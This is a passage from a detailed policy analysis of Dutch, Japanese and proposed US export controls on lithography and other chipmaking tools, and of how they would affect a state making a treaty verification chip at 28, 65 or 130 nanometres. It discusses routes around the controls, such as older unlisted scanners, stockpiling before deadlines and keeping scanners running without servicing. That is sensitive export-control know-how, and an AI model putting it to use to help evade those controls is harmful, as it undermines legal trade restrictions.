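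The committee agrees with the critics, and its main recommendation would change the outcome for the example chip. It wants country-wide controls on tools for "foundational" chips, those above 16/14 and up to 40 nanometres, which would include the 28-nanometre version. The controls would cover every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, plus any other chokepoint machine. The committee classes the 65- and 130-nanometre versions as "legacy" and does not single them out, but a 65-nanometre line on 300-millimetre wafers would still lose access to new tools. A 130-nanometre line on 200-millimetre wafers would lose access only to the chokepoint machines. Members of Congress have since proposed their own country-wide bans.

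## Dutch and Japanese licences for deep-ultraviolet scanners

The 28-nanometre version of the example chip needs at least one immersion scanner, and outside China only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make them. Both governments require export licences for all but the least accurate immersion scanners, whatever the buyer's plant produces, but not for dry scanners. A state could therefore buy new dry scanners for the 130- and 65-nanometre versions without a licence. For the 28-nanometre version, it would need either a licence or an older immersion scanner that aligns too inaccurately to be controlled.

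### The two numbers that define a controlled scanner

The lists describe a scanner by the smallest feature it can print and by its overlay. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the formula for the first number in its 2023 rule:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is in nanometres, and the aperture is the largest the machine can use. K represents how closely a plant approaches the optical limit, and the rule fixes it at 0.25. A scanner meets the first test if the result is 45 nanometres or less.

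At this K, the formula gives half the smallest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure, which is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. The table also gives results for other scanners and for the K of 0.35 that earlier lists used.

| Scanner | Aperture | Smallest feature, K = 0.25 (nm) | Smallest feature, K = 0.35 (nm) |
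|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 1.35 | 36 | 50 |
| 193 nm immersion, 2006 model | 1.20 | 40 | 56 |
| 193 nm dry | 0.93 | 52 | 73 |
| 248 nm dry | 0.93 | 67 | 93 |
| 248 nm dry, older model | 0.70 | 89 | 124 |

With K at 0.25, the 45-nanometre limit covers any 193-nanometre scanner with an aperture above about 1.07, which includes the immersion machines in the table but no dry scanners. With K at 0.35, a scanner would need an aperture of 1.5 to be covered, and no water-immersion scanner reaches that. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories* (a distributor's copy of the older US entry) and the EU entry in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) both combine the 45-nanometre limit with a K of 0.35 and have no overlay test. Those lists covered only scanners with wavelengths below 193 nanometres, which in practice meant extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Governments could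 therefore control immersion scanners by lowering K to 0.25 and keeping the 45-nanometre limit.

A 28-nanometre plant prints metal lines about 45 nanometres wide. On a scanner with an aperture of 1.35, that gives a K of 0.31, which is between the two legal values, so neither constant is obviously right.

The second number is "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error between layers printed by the same machine. The 2023 US rule has two overlay bands, one up to 1.50 nanometres and one from 1.50 to 2.4 nanometres. A scanner is on the list only if it meets the feature-size test and falls into one of these bands. The US amended the same part of its control list in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), but the later Dutch and Japanese texts still use these numbers.

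Overlay is a sensible measure for controls meant to stop advanced chips, because the finest layers of those chips take several passes on an immersion scanner. The 28-nanometre version of the example chip needs only one pass for its tightest metal layer, so it can be made with a less accurate scanner.

A plant can also correct some misalignment by reprinting layers. ChinaTalk describes how engineers measure the pattern in the photoresist before etching and, if the error is too large, strip the resist and print the layer again with corrections. Large plants avoid this because it ties up scanners and measuring tools. For a million small verification chips, printing every layer twice would take only about two days of scanner time. Reprinting would help with errors from the wafer or earlier steps, but it would not remove the scanner's own alignment error.

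### How the Dutch list grew

The first Dutch rule, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. From 1 September 2023, exporters needed a ministerial licence to send listed equipment from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. For deep-ultraviolet scanners, the thresholds were a feature size of 45 nanometres, calculated with K at 0.25, and an overlay of up to 1.50 nanometres. These thresholds covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its later immersion models. The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

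A licence did not guarantee delivery. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the Dutch government partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners in 2023, affecting a small number of customers in China.

The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, came under American control first. US licensing rules can cover a foreign-made machine because of its American content, but normally only if that content exceeds a minimum share. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the minimum for scanners in this overlay range if they were to be used for advanced-node chips. It made an exception for scanners exported from a country that had put them on its own control list.

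Since 7 September 2024, ASML has had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export two of its deep-ultraviolet scanner models (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024; ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that members of the Dutch parliament had raised concerns about sovereignty and that ASML had struggled with two sets of requirements. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason for the change (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

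ASML called this a technical change, which is fair for advanced plants, since they already needed an American licence, but not for mature ones. The American requirement depended on what the plant made, so before September 2024 a Chinese plant making nothing below 28 nanometres could apparently have bought an NXT:1980i without a licence from either government. Under the Dutch rule, every buyer outside the EU needs a Dutch licence.

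The government expected nine applications for these models at first and five a year afterwards. The number of machines could be higher, since the licence that the government partly revoked covered two models and more than one customer.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the list again from 1 April 2025. It added some inspection, deposition and cleaning tools, and equipment that raises a listed scanner's throughput by at least 1%. It also added software that optimises the patterns on deep-ultraviolet masks, with no node threshold. Even a plant working at 130 nanometres would therefore need a licence to get such software from the Netherlands, though it could use a program from elsewhere or one it already has.

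In November 2025 the EU added the more accurate scanners to its own control list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) therefore removed scanners with an overlay of up to 1.50 nanometres from the Dutch list and kept national controls on those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Licences already issued remained valid. This changed very little for buyers in China, because ASML still applies to the Dutch authorities for licences for both groups of scanners.

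### What ASML can sell to a mature Chinese plant

The table applies the lists of November 2025 to a Chinese plant that makes only mature chips.

| ASML machine | Smallest feature, K = 0.25 (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Export licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Not relevant: wavelength below 193 nm | Any | Required |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 36 | Up to 1.50 | Required, under the EU list |
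| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 36 | 1.50–2.40 | Required, under the Dutch list |
| Older, less accurate immersion scanners | 36–40 | Above 2.40 | Not required by the scanner entries |
| 193 nm dry scanners | 52 or more | Any | Not required by the scanner entries |
| 248 nm dry scanners, such as the XT:860N and XT:1060K | 67 or more | Any | Not required by the scanner entries |

ASML did not distinguish between variants of the NXT:1980i, such as the Di and the newer Fi, in its announcement. Scanners in either band would require a licence, so the difference affects only which list applies.

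The realistic new purchase for a 28-nanometre plant is an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i. The plant does not need an NXT:2000i or ASML's best EUV machines, which Verdict writes the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship to China. ASML applies for a licence through customs, and has to name the destination, the recipient and the end user. It can also use the form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs administration, to make a trial application, which could show whether a sale has a chance before the parties commit. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke it later for reasons of foreign or security policy.

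The Dutch rules contain no presumption for or against mature plants. The explanatory notes justify the controls by the military uses of chips with an "advanced architecture", a description that hardly fits a 28-nanometre chip with flat transistors. ASML expected the 2024 change to have no effect on its finances, so it probably expected to go on selling these models. But the notes to the 2023 rule also mention the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, a ground broad enough to justify refusing almost any Chinese buyer. The Dutch government objects to a bill in the US Congress that would leave it much less discretion.

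An older immersion scanner avoids the question. The NXT:1970i is the oldest model in ASML's announcement, so its predecessors, such as the XT:1900i of 2007, presumably have an overlay above 2.40 nanometres. They are adequate, since chipmakers were producing 28-nanometre chips in volume by 2011, four years before the NXT:1980Di came out. The buyer would probably have to find one second-hand and check its specification, including any upgrades. Another advantage is that the Dutch list covers parts specially designed for listed scanners, but not parts made only for unlisted ones.

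### Japan's scanner controls

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a translation of the documents, points out that the controls apply to every destination, although press reports had described them as aimed at China. METI's outline of the change (2023) says the ministry wanted to prevent military use and took other countries' latest controls into account.

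Japan's scanner entry had the 45-nanometre limit and the K of 0.25, but no overlay test. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on security export controls, had asked for one in its comments on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), arguing that METI should keep a future international agreement in mind. Without the test, Japan controlled immersion scanners that the Netherlands did not.

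The ministry added a limit of 2.4 nanometres on 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch extension took effect. The change loosened Japan's scanner rule, while the extension had tightened the Dutch one, leaving both countries with the same limit. In its briefing on the revision, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), METI attributed the new thresholds to the need for a level playing field.

Nikon's immersion scanners therefore need a METI licence if their overlay is 2.4 nanometres or better. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* lists all immersion machines as controlled, which was right under the 2023 text but is now too broad. Nikon's dry 193-nanometre scanners cannot meet the feature-size test. Neither can Canon's scanners, which use light of 248 nanometres or longer.

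Canon also sells nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. These are not a way round the scanner rules, because the Japanese text of April 2026, reproduced in CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), also covers imprint machines that can make lines of 45 nanometres or less. It has a separate entry for those with an overlay of 4.0 nanometres or better. The metal lines of the chip's 28-nanometre version are right at the 45-nanometre limit.

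The same text keeps the old test, with K at 0.35, alongside the new one. The old test covers no scanner now on sale, but it would cover a future one with an aperture of 1.5, whatever its overlay. Another entry covers equipment that upgrades an immersion scanner to meet both current thresholds, or that makes a listed scanner at least 1% faster. This stops a buyer from importing a scanner that aligns layers less accurately without a licence, and then importing the upgrade without one too. A state making only the 28-nanometre chip could do without the upgrade.

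### The rest of Japan's list

Japan's other entries matter for a plant that would replace American deposition and etch tools with Japanese ones. CISTEC's index of application forms includes dry and wet etchers and machines that deposit metals, silicon-carbon films and carbon masks. Tom's Hardware names Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Lasertec among the companies affected. DigiTimes adds Kokusai Electric and Ulvac, and reports that most of the 23 items relate to chips at 10 to 14 nanometres and below.

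Many of the limits closely follow the American ones, so a tool that clears the US list will often clear Japan's as well. But two entries in the 2024 revision could affect a mature plant:

- Some deposition machines for silicon-carbon films are on the list, with the same 100-nanometre pitch limit that could catch tools for the 28-nanometre version under the American list. The revision extended this entry to vertical furnaces, which treat a stack of wafers at once.
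- A cleaning tool is on the list if it removes polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum so that copper can go on next. This entry has no dimensions, and could therefore include a tool for copper wiring at 65 or even 130 nanometres. METI excludes deposition machines from it, so a plant could probably avoid the problem by buying a deposition machine that also does the cleaning.

Later additions concern measurement more than manufacturing. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) translates a proposal for tighter rules on testing and measuring equipment, design software and materials. METI's amending ordinance followed on 3 April 2025. TIMEWELL, a Japanese software vendor, describes a version in force since 14 February 2026 and says another amendment is pending.

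In a May 2026 guide, CISTEC (2026) lists a Japanese entry for inspection tools beside an American one and warns that the two may not match exactly. The American entry covers machines for 300-millimetre wafers that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less and use one of several light or electron sources. The Dutch list uses the same limits. A 21-nanometre defect is about half the width of a metal line at the 28-nanometre node, so a plant might well want such a machine. A less sensitive machine would miss some defects and probably lower the yield, but a plant that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand wafers can accept that.

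The 2024 revision could also hinder the other route to a trusted chip, which is to inspect the rival's. METI added controls on scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips, if they meet a long set of conditions. These include positioning the sample to within 30 nanometres, recording images of more than 200 million pixels and using an accelerating voltage above 21 kilovolts. METI's notes explicitly include microscopes intended to recover a chip's design. METI also controls programs that turn the images into a multi-layer layout or a netlist. This is very close to the equipment that Baker and colleagues want verifiers to use. An inspectorate would need a licence to buy it from Japan, as would a state that wanted to check its rival's chips at home.

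### Where Japan's reach differs from the American rule

Japan controls exports of listed machines to all destinations, while the 2023 US scanner entry applies only to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The difference is smaller in practice. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* notes a simpler procedure for exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but not China.

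The American rules are broader in two other ways. First, they can apply to foreign-made machines, as ASML found with the NXT:1980i. Nikon should have been exempt from that rule from the start, because Japan already had immersion scanners on its control list. Second, the American restrictions also depend on the buyer and its plant. Japan too has a catch-all control for unlisted goods, but one company complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that no ally had comparably limited its own nationals' work for advanced Chinese plants.

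Japan can be stricter than the United States with a plant that makes only mature chips. Evidence of what the plant makes can satisfy the American plant test, but the same evidence could only support a licence application for an immersion scanner from Japan or the Netherlands.

### Buying a scanner for the example chip

No government has published a decision on a scanner for a treaty chip, so the following is inferred from the lists. The assumed buyer is an unlisted Chinese company that has a mature plant and needs to buy at least one new scanner.

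Making the 130-nanometre version requires a 248-nanometre scanner. The formula gives 67 to 89 nanometres for this scanner, far above the limit, so no Dutch or Japanese scanner entry applies. ASML, Nikon and Canon all make such machines, so a refusal by one would not end the project.

The 65-nanometre version needs a dry 193-nanometre scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.85 to 0.93. Its minimum resolvable feature size is therefore 57 to 52 nanometres, which is above the limit, so this version also needs no licence. Fewer suppliers make suitable scanners, and ASML and Nikon are the obvious candidates. For both versions, the Dutch control on mask software is more likely to cause problems than the scanner.

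At 28 nanometres, only the immersion scanner raises a licensing problem. The plant could apply for a Dutch licence for an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i, or for a Japanese licence for a Nikon machine. It could also look for an older immersion scanner that is not on the lists, or try to print the metal layer in two passes on dry scanners.

Even after delivery, the plant would depend on Dutch permission for as long as it ran the scanner, because the Dutch list also includes specially designed parts for the NXT:1980i and software and technology for using it.

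The treaty might help the application, since the rival government could confirm that it had agreed to the chip. But the end user might be a state security agency, and such customers make licensing officials suspicious. The small size of the job would not reassure them, because the scanner would be free within days to print layers for more advanced chips. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why the state does not make the 65-nanometre version, which needs no scanner licence.

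## The MATCH Act and a ban on immersion scanners and their servicing

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act), would take much of that decision away from Dutch officials. It would block further shipments of immersion scanners to most of China, including the oldest and least accurate models, and could give the United States control over repairs to scanners already installed there. It would affect the 28-nanometre version of the example chip more than any rule now in force. A state that already has a working immersion scanner could probably still make the chip, because the production run is so short, but a state planning to buy a scanner later would have a serious problem.

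As of 5 December 2026, the act is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's view that this was a significant endorsement. Leaders were expected to release the package within days, after which both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it. A late change is possible. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to strip a similar chip measure from the defence bill.

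### How the text changed

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from 2 April. It would ban exports to China of all immersion scanners, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and of some etch and deposition tools. At the time, ASML needed licences only for its more accurate immersion machines (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The ban would also apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but would exempt plants that foreign companies already own and run in those countries.

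The April bill adds a second, wider ban for "covered facilities". These include any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and any plant with ties to certain companies, even if it makes no advanced chips. The companies are SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. A plant is covered if one of these companies has ever owned it, directs its chipmaking or has a joint research agreement with it. A covered facility could buy almost nothing from abroad, at any node, because the bill counts a foreign machine as American if it contains a chip presumably made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

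Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors removed some restrictions after allies and US technology companies objected, but kept the one on immersion scanners. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. A Senate counterpart, S. 4281, was still in committee.

The scaled-back text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), no longer names immersion scanners. Instead it uses the US control-list entry for less accurate scanners and deletes the overlay condition. This leaves essentially the test for a smallest feature of 45 nanometres, which immersion scanners meet and dry ones do not. The amendment also drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of companies and removes the clause on research partners. It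 keeps SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an older procurement law, if they were under US end-user or end-use controls on 1 January 2026.

In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a third version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version calls for US officials to consult allies when they draw up the list of tools, shortens the minimum list, and lets officials report to Congress in confidence. These changes do not affect the outcome for an immersion scanner.

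The final column below gives the terms that Faisal reports for the December deal.

| | April bill | Committee substitute | June amendment | December deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion scanners for Chinese-owned plants | Refused | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal | Restricted |
| Companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and partners of any of them | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already restricted; Chinese toolmakers | As in the substitute | Not public |
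| Servicing of restricted tools | Refused | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs US permission |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | Not public |

The deal seems to combine the April bill's short deadline with the later texts' softer servicing rule. For a treaty chip, the most important unknown is which companies are on the list. If negotiators went back to the April definition, mature plants with no immersion scanners could lose their suppliers.

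The defence bill has been the likely vehicle since the summer. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into it, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*), which left the two chambers to agree on a joint text.

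### If the allies do not align

In every House version, American diplomats first ask the supplier countries to adopt the same controls. At the deadline, US officials either certify to Congress that all of them have done so or name those that have not. The United States then imposes the controls itself for any country they name. It can do so by claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine or by restricting what the manufacturer may do with American components.

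The second method is probably stronger against ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in San Diego for ASML's deep-ultraviolet scanners. Washington could let Cymer supply the lasers only on condition that the finished scanners do not go to China. The substitute and the June amendment require officials to assess deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. They also require letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers setting out their obligations and the penalties for ignoring them.

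These two texts, unlike the April bill, contain a clause that could weaken the measures above. Under the clause, the act cannot be read as requiring unilateral controls if allied controls would not have "the same practical effect". This protects American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign competitors. But if the Netherlands refused to align and ASML found a way to ship anyway, an administration that wanted to avoid a fight could cite the clause as a reason not to act.

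The deadlines also leave time to buy scanners. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, 150 days would end on 19 May 2027 and 240 days on 17 August. With the longest extension, the limit would also be 17 August under the April bill, and 16 October under the later texts. The drafters expected buyers to use this time, since officials who want an extension must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. For the example chip, a state needs only one more scanner, or perhaps two, and the existing Dutch and Japanese licence requirements would be the main obstacle until the deadline.

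### The argument for banning older scanners

The sponsors argue that China is exploiting gaps in the present controls to make advanced chips, which it needs for AI and for its armed forces. The technical basis for this argument is sound, because an immersion scanner that prints a 28-nanometre chip in single passes can print a 7-nanometre chip in several. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, before it used EUV machines. The House Select Committee reported a surge in orders for one older immersion model, which is consistent with the sponsors' concern but does not prove that any machine reached an advanced plant.

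Overlay limits are also a less reliable dividing line than they seem, because a less accurate scanner can do more advanced work than its overlay figure would lead one to expect, with some loss of yield. A plant can do this by printing one set of lines, coating their sides with a thin film and then removing the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines of film. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the scanner does not have to align a second set of lines with the first. It still has to align the cuts and the next layer.

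The other gap is servicing, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* considers the critical part of the act. US toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. A sales ban alone leaves those machines running for years, but a servicing ban would reduce what China can make with the equipment it already has.

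This argument is strongest for accurate scanners in advanced plants and weaker for a machine with an overlay above 2.4 nanometres in a plant that makes only 28-nanometre chips. To justify banning that machine, the sponsors have to assume that it would eventually be moved or its owner would start making more advanced chips. Both are possible, but inspections could also address them. All the House versions restrict immersion scanners across the country and make no exception for a Chinese owner that can prove what its plant makes.

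### The Dutch government's objection and ASML's

The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The government told Politico that the act's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, similarly argued in letters to the Dutch parliament, described on ChinaTalk, that countries should be responsible for their own export controls.

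The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) that members of the Dutch parliament back the government and that some want protective measures at the European level. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) also lists support for machines already delivered among the matters in dispute.

This objection is about who decides, and the Netherlands could in principle make the same decision itself. It already licenses most of the immersion scanners in question, but the act would require it to presume refusal for every Chinese-owned plant and to control the oldest machines too. Dutch officials would then have very little room to judge a treaty chip on its merits.

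ASML argues that a ban would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in opposing the ban, since it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. This is probably an upper limit, because it would equal ASML's entire sales to China if its annual sales were $45 billion, and most Chinese plants could still buy dry scanners.

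Dassen is probably right about the incentive. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to buy a worse Chinese machine, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand for equipment remained strong. Once ASML's machines are unavailable, chipmakers have to help Chinese suppliers improve theirs. But China began its campaign to replace foreign tools long before this bill, and the act would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. Which effect is larger depends on how close China is to a usable immersion scanner of its own, and a scanner that arrives in ten years would not help a state that wants a treaty chip within a few.

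### What servicing a scanner involves

The House texts define servicing very broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on adjusting the process. On an immersion scanner, several systems need this kind of attention:

- **The laser.** An electric discharge in a gas containing fluorine produces the 193-nanometre light. The discharge wears away the electrodes and dirties the windows, so technicians refresh the gas often and replace the chamber from time to time.
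- **The lens.** Intense ultraviolet light slowly alters the glass and leaves deposits on it. Engineers measure the resulting distortions and adjust the lens to compensate.
- **The water system.** A device below the lens holds a thin layer of very pure water in place while the wafer moves under it. Worn seals or dirt cause bubbles and stray droplets, which leave defects in the pattern.
- **The stages and sensors.** These position the wafer to within a few nanometres. They drift, and engineers recalibrate them with reference wafers.
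- **The software.** It runs the corrections for all of the above, and it also helps engineers find out what has failed.

Without servicing, a scanner's output would probably fall in steps, as a part failed and the machine stood idle until someone found or made another. Its overlay would probably worsen more gradually, as calibration became less accurate. The plant's own engineers usually do some of the routine work, and American law could not realistically stop Chinese technicians from repairing a scanner in China. But they would struggle to get the parts, the diagnostic software and the manufacturer's experience with rare faults.

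A 28-nanometre production line can tolerate more scanner drift than an advanced one. A common rule of thumb allows a total misalignment of about a fifth of the line width, which is 9 nanometres for the chip's 45-nanometre metal lines. Other sources of error take up part of that allowance, but a scanner that starts with an error of 2.4 nanometres could perhaps get twice as bad before the chip suffered much. A 7-nanometre chip printed in several passes has a much smaller margin. A servicing ban would therefore stop advanced production first, as its sponsors intend, while the same ageing scanner could go on making verification chips for some time.

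### How many chips an unserviced scanner could make

The laser is the easiest part to check. If it fired 6,000 pulses a second for the whole 13 seconds that a wafer spends in a scanner running at 275 wafers an hour, each pass would take about 79,000 pulses. This is an overestimate, because the laser doesn't fire while the stage moves between fields. Making a million small chips would take 6,800 passes, or about 0.5 billion pulses, and making a million large ones would take 80,000 passes, or about 6.3 billion pulses. A laser chamber typically lasts tens of billions of pulses, so a plant with a fairly new chamber could finish either job without replacing it.

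How quickly the whole machine would decline is much less certain. If output falls by half in every fixed period, the total number of passes left in the machine is:

total passes = starting rate × halving time ÷ 0.693

The table starts from 69 wafers an hour, a quarter of the advertised 275. It assumes the immersion scanner prints all 40 layers, although a real line would print most of them on dry machines. Large chips have an area of 100 square millimetres and a yield of 80%.

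| Output halves every | Passes left | Small chips | Large chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 870,000 | 128 million | 10.9 million |
| 6 months | 430,000 | 64 million | 5.4 million |
| 1 month | 72,000 | 11 million | 0.9 million |

Even a machine whose output halved every month could make several million small chips before it stopped. This estimate leaves out yield, which would fall as defects and misalignment increased. If only a tenth as many chips worked, the machine in the last row would still produce about a million working small chips.

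A sudden failure is a bigger danger than a slow decline. A plant with one scanner would produce nothing if a part broke on the first day and nobody could replace it. A plant with three scanners is much safer. If each had a 30% chance of failing permanently during the run, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be under 3%. The failures would not be fully independent, because machines of the same model tend to wear out the same parts, but the plant could also take parts from one scanner to repair another.

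A treaty that lasts for decades is harder to supply with chips. The small volume helps again, because a state could make replacements in advance and store them, and finished chips keep far better than an unserviced scanner. But the design of a stored chip cannot be changed. If someone finds a hardware flaw ten years later, the state will have to make a new version, and the 28-nanometre line may no longer be running.

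### The 28-nanometre version under the act

No final text exists, so the cases below use the House versions and the reported terms of the deal. In each case, the plant is a mature-node plant owned by a Chinese company unconnected to the companies singled out. How these rules would apply to a treaty chip is again an inference.

If the plant already has an immersion scanner and ASML continues to service it, the plant can still make the chip. Under the later House texts and the reported deal, servicing requires an American licence or permission. The texts set no presumption against granting one. But the United States would probably be the other main party to the treaty, and it could slow or stop China's production of treaty chips by not answering a repair request. The April bill is harsher because its country-wide ban includes servicing. ASML would have to stop servicing every immersion scanner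 in Chinese-owned plants, including those used for mature nodes.

If servicing stops, the plant can probably still complete a first run, for the reasons given above. Before the deadline, it could best prepare by having ASML overhaul the scanner and by buying spare parts. It could also use the scanner only for the layers that need immersion. If that is 10 of the 40 layers, the scanner makes a quarter of the passes and wears more slowly.

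If a stockpiled immersion scanner were still in its crate when the rules took effect, the plant would need American permission to have ASML set it up, because servicing includes installation and calibration. Installing one without the manufacturer is very hard. The toolmakers' remarks in 2024 about machines that Chinese buyers had not yet absorbed suggest that some plants may be in this position. A state that wanted to keep a scanner in reserve for the treaty chip would do better to install and test it early, even if it then stood idle.

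A plant with no immersion scanner would have few options under the act. A licence application for a new one would face refusal or a presumption of refusal, whichever country the scanner came from. The act would also cover the older machines that the Dutch and Japanese lists now leave out, because it drops the overlay test. The rules also restrict transfers within China, so they would apply to a purchase from another Chinese company, although Washington would find such a sale hard to detect or prevent. The plant could still try to print the metal layer in two passes on dry scanners.

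The act exempts foreign companies that already run 28-nanometre plants in China, so they could keep buying and servicing immersion scanners there. China could order its verification chips from such a plant, but it would have to trust the foreign owner. If a Chinese company bought the plant to avoid this, the exemption would end.

A treaty would not automatically change these restrictions. The House texts have no exception for arms control or verification, and their waiver only postpones the deadline. Under a presumption of denial, officials could still approve a scanner for a treaty chip. Under the April bill's flat policy of denial, the treaty parties would probably have to wait for Congress to change the law or for the act to expire after five years.

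### The 65- and 130-nanometre versions

Neither version needs an immersion scanner, so the effect depends on who owns the plant. The table shows this effect on new dry scanners and on servicing.

| Owner of the plant | April bill | Substitute and June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company with no connection to those singled out | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Hua Hong | Sales and servicing refused | No direct effect |
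| Chinese company with a research agreement with Huawei | Sales and servicing refused | No direct effect |
| SMIC | Sales and servicing refused | Sales refused or presumed refused; servicing needs a licence |

Under the April bill, a 130-nanometre line at Hua Hong would lose its foreign suppliers just as completely as an advanced line at SMIC. Hua Hong specialises in mature chips, so a government looking for a plant to make a security processor would naturally consider it. The bill would require that government to find a plant that had never belonged to a listed company or agreed to do research with one, which could be difficult because Huawei has so many partners in the industry. Under the later texts, Hua Hong would be an acceptable choice as long as the plant made no advanced chips.

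The later wording on SMIC is ambiguous. It covers the facilities of a company "that is restricted" by existing US controls, and the quoted phrase could describe either the company or the individual plant. If it describes the company, every SMIC line is covered, including the oldest, but if it describes the plant, some mature lines might not be. A cautious supplier would assume that all of them are covered.

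A covered plant could run out of supplies before its scanner fails. The ban extends to anything the United States can bring under its rules, which may include Japanese photoresist. Photoresist often keeps for only six months to a year, so the plant could not store enough for a long programme. It would have to print its chips quickly or use Chinese resist.

A plant with none of these connections still faces the risk that more tools will be restricted. The House texts set only minimum lists, and officials must also look each year for other tools that China does not make in high volume at a comparable standard. A dry 193-nanometre scanner might well qualify. Adding it would threaten the 65-nanometre version, and adding 248-nanometre scanners would threaten the 130-nanometre one. The legal case for restricting foreign dry scanners weakens as China's own improve.

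## China's attempt to equip mature fabs with domestic tools

If foreign suppliers stopped all sales, spare parts and repairs, China could probably still make the 130-nanometre version of the example chip on Chinese machines. The 65-nanometre version would be at the limit of the best dry scanner that a Chinese company has in series production. The 28-nanometre version would depend on a few immersion scanners that Chinese plants are still testing. For the other manufacturing steps, Chinese companies sell tools they describe as good enough for 28 nanometres.

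### The rest of the line

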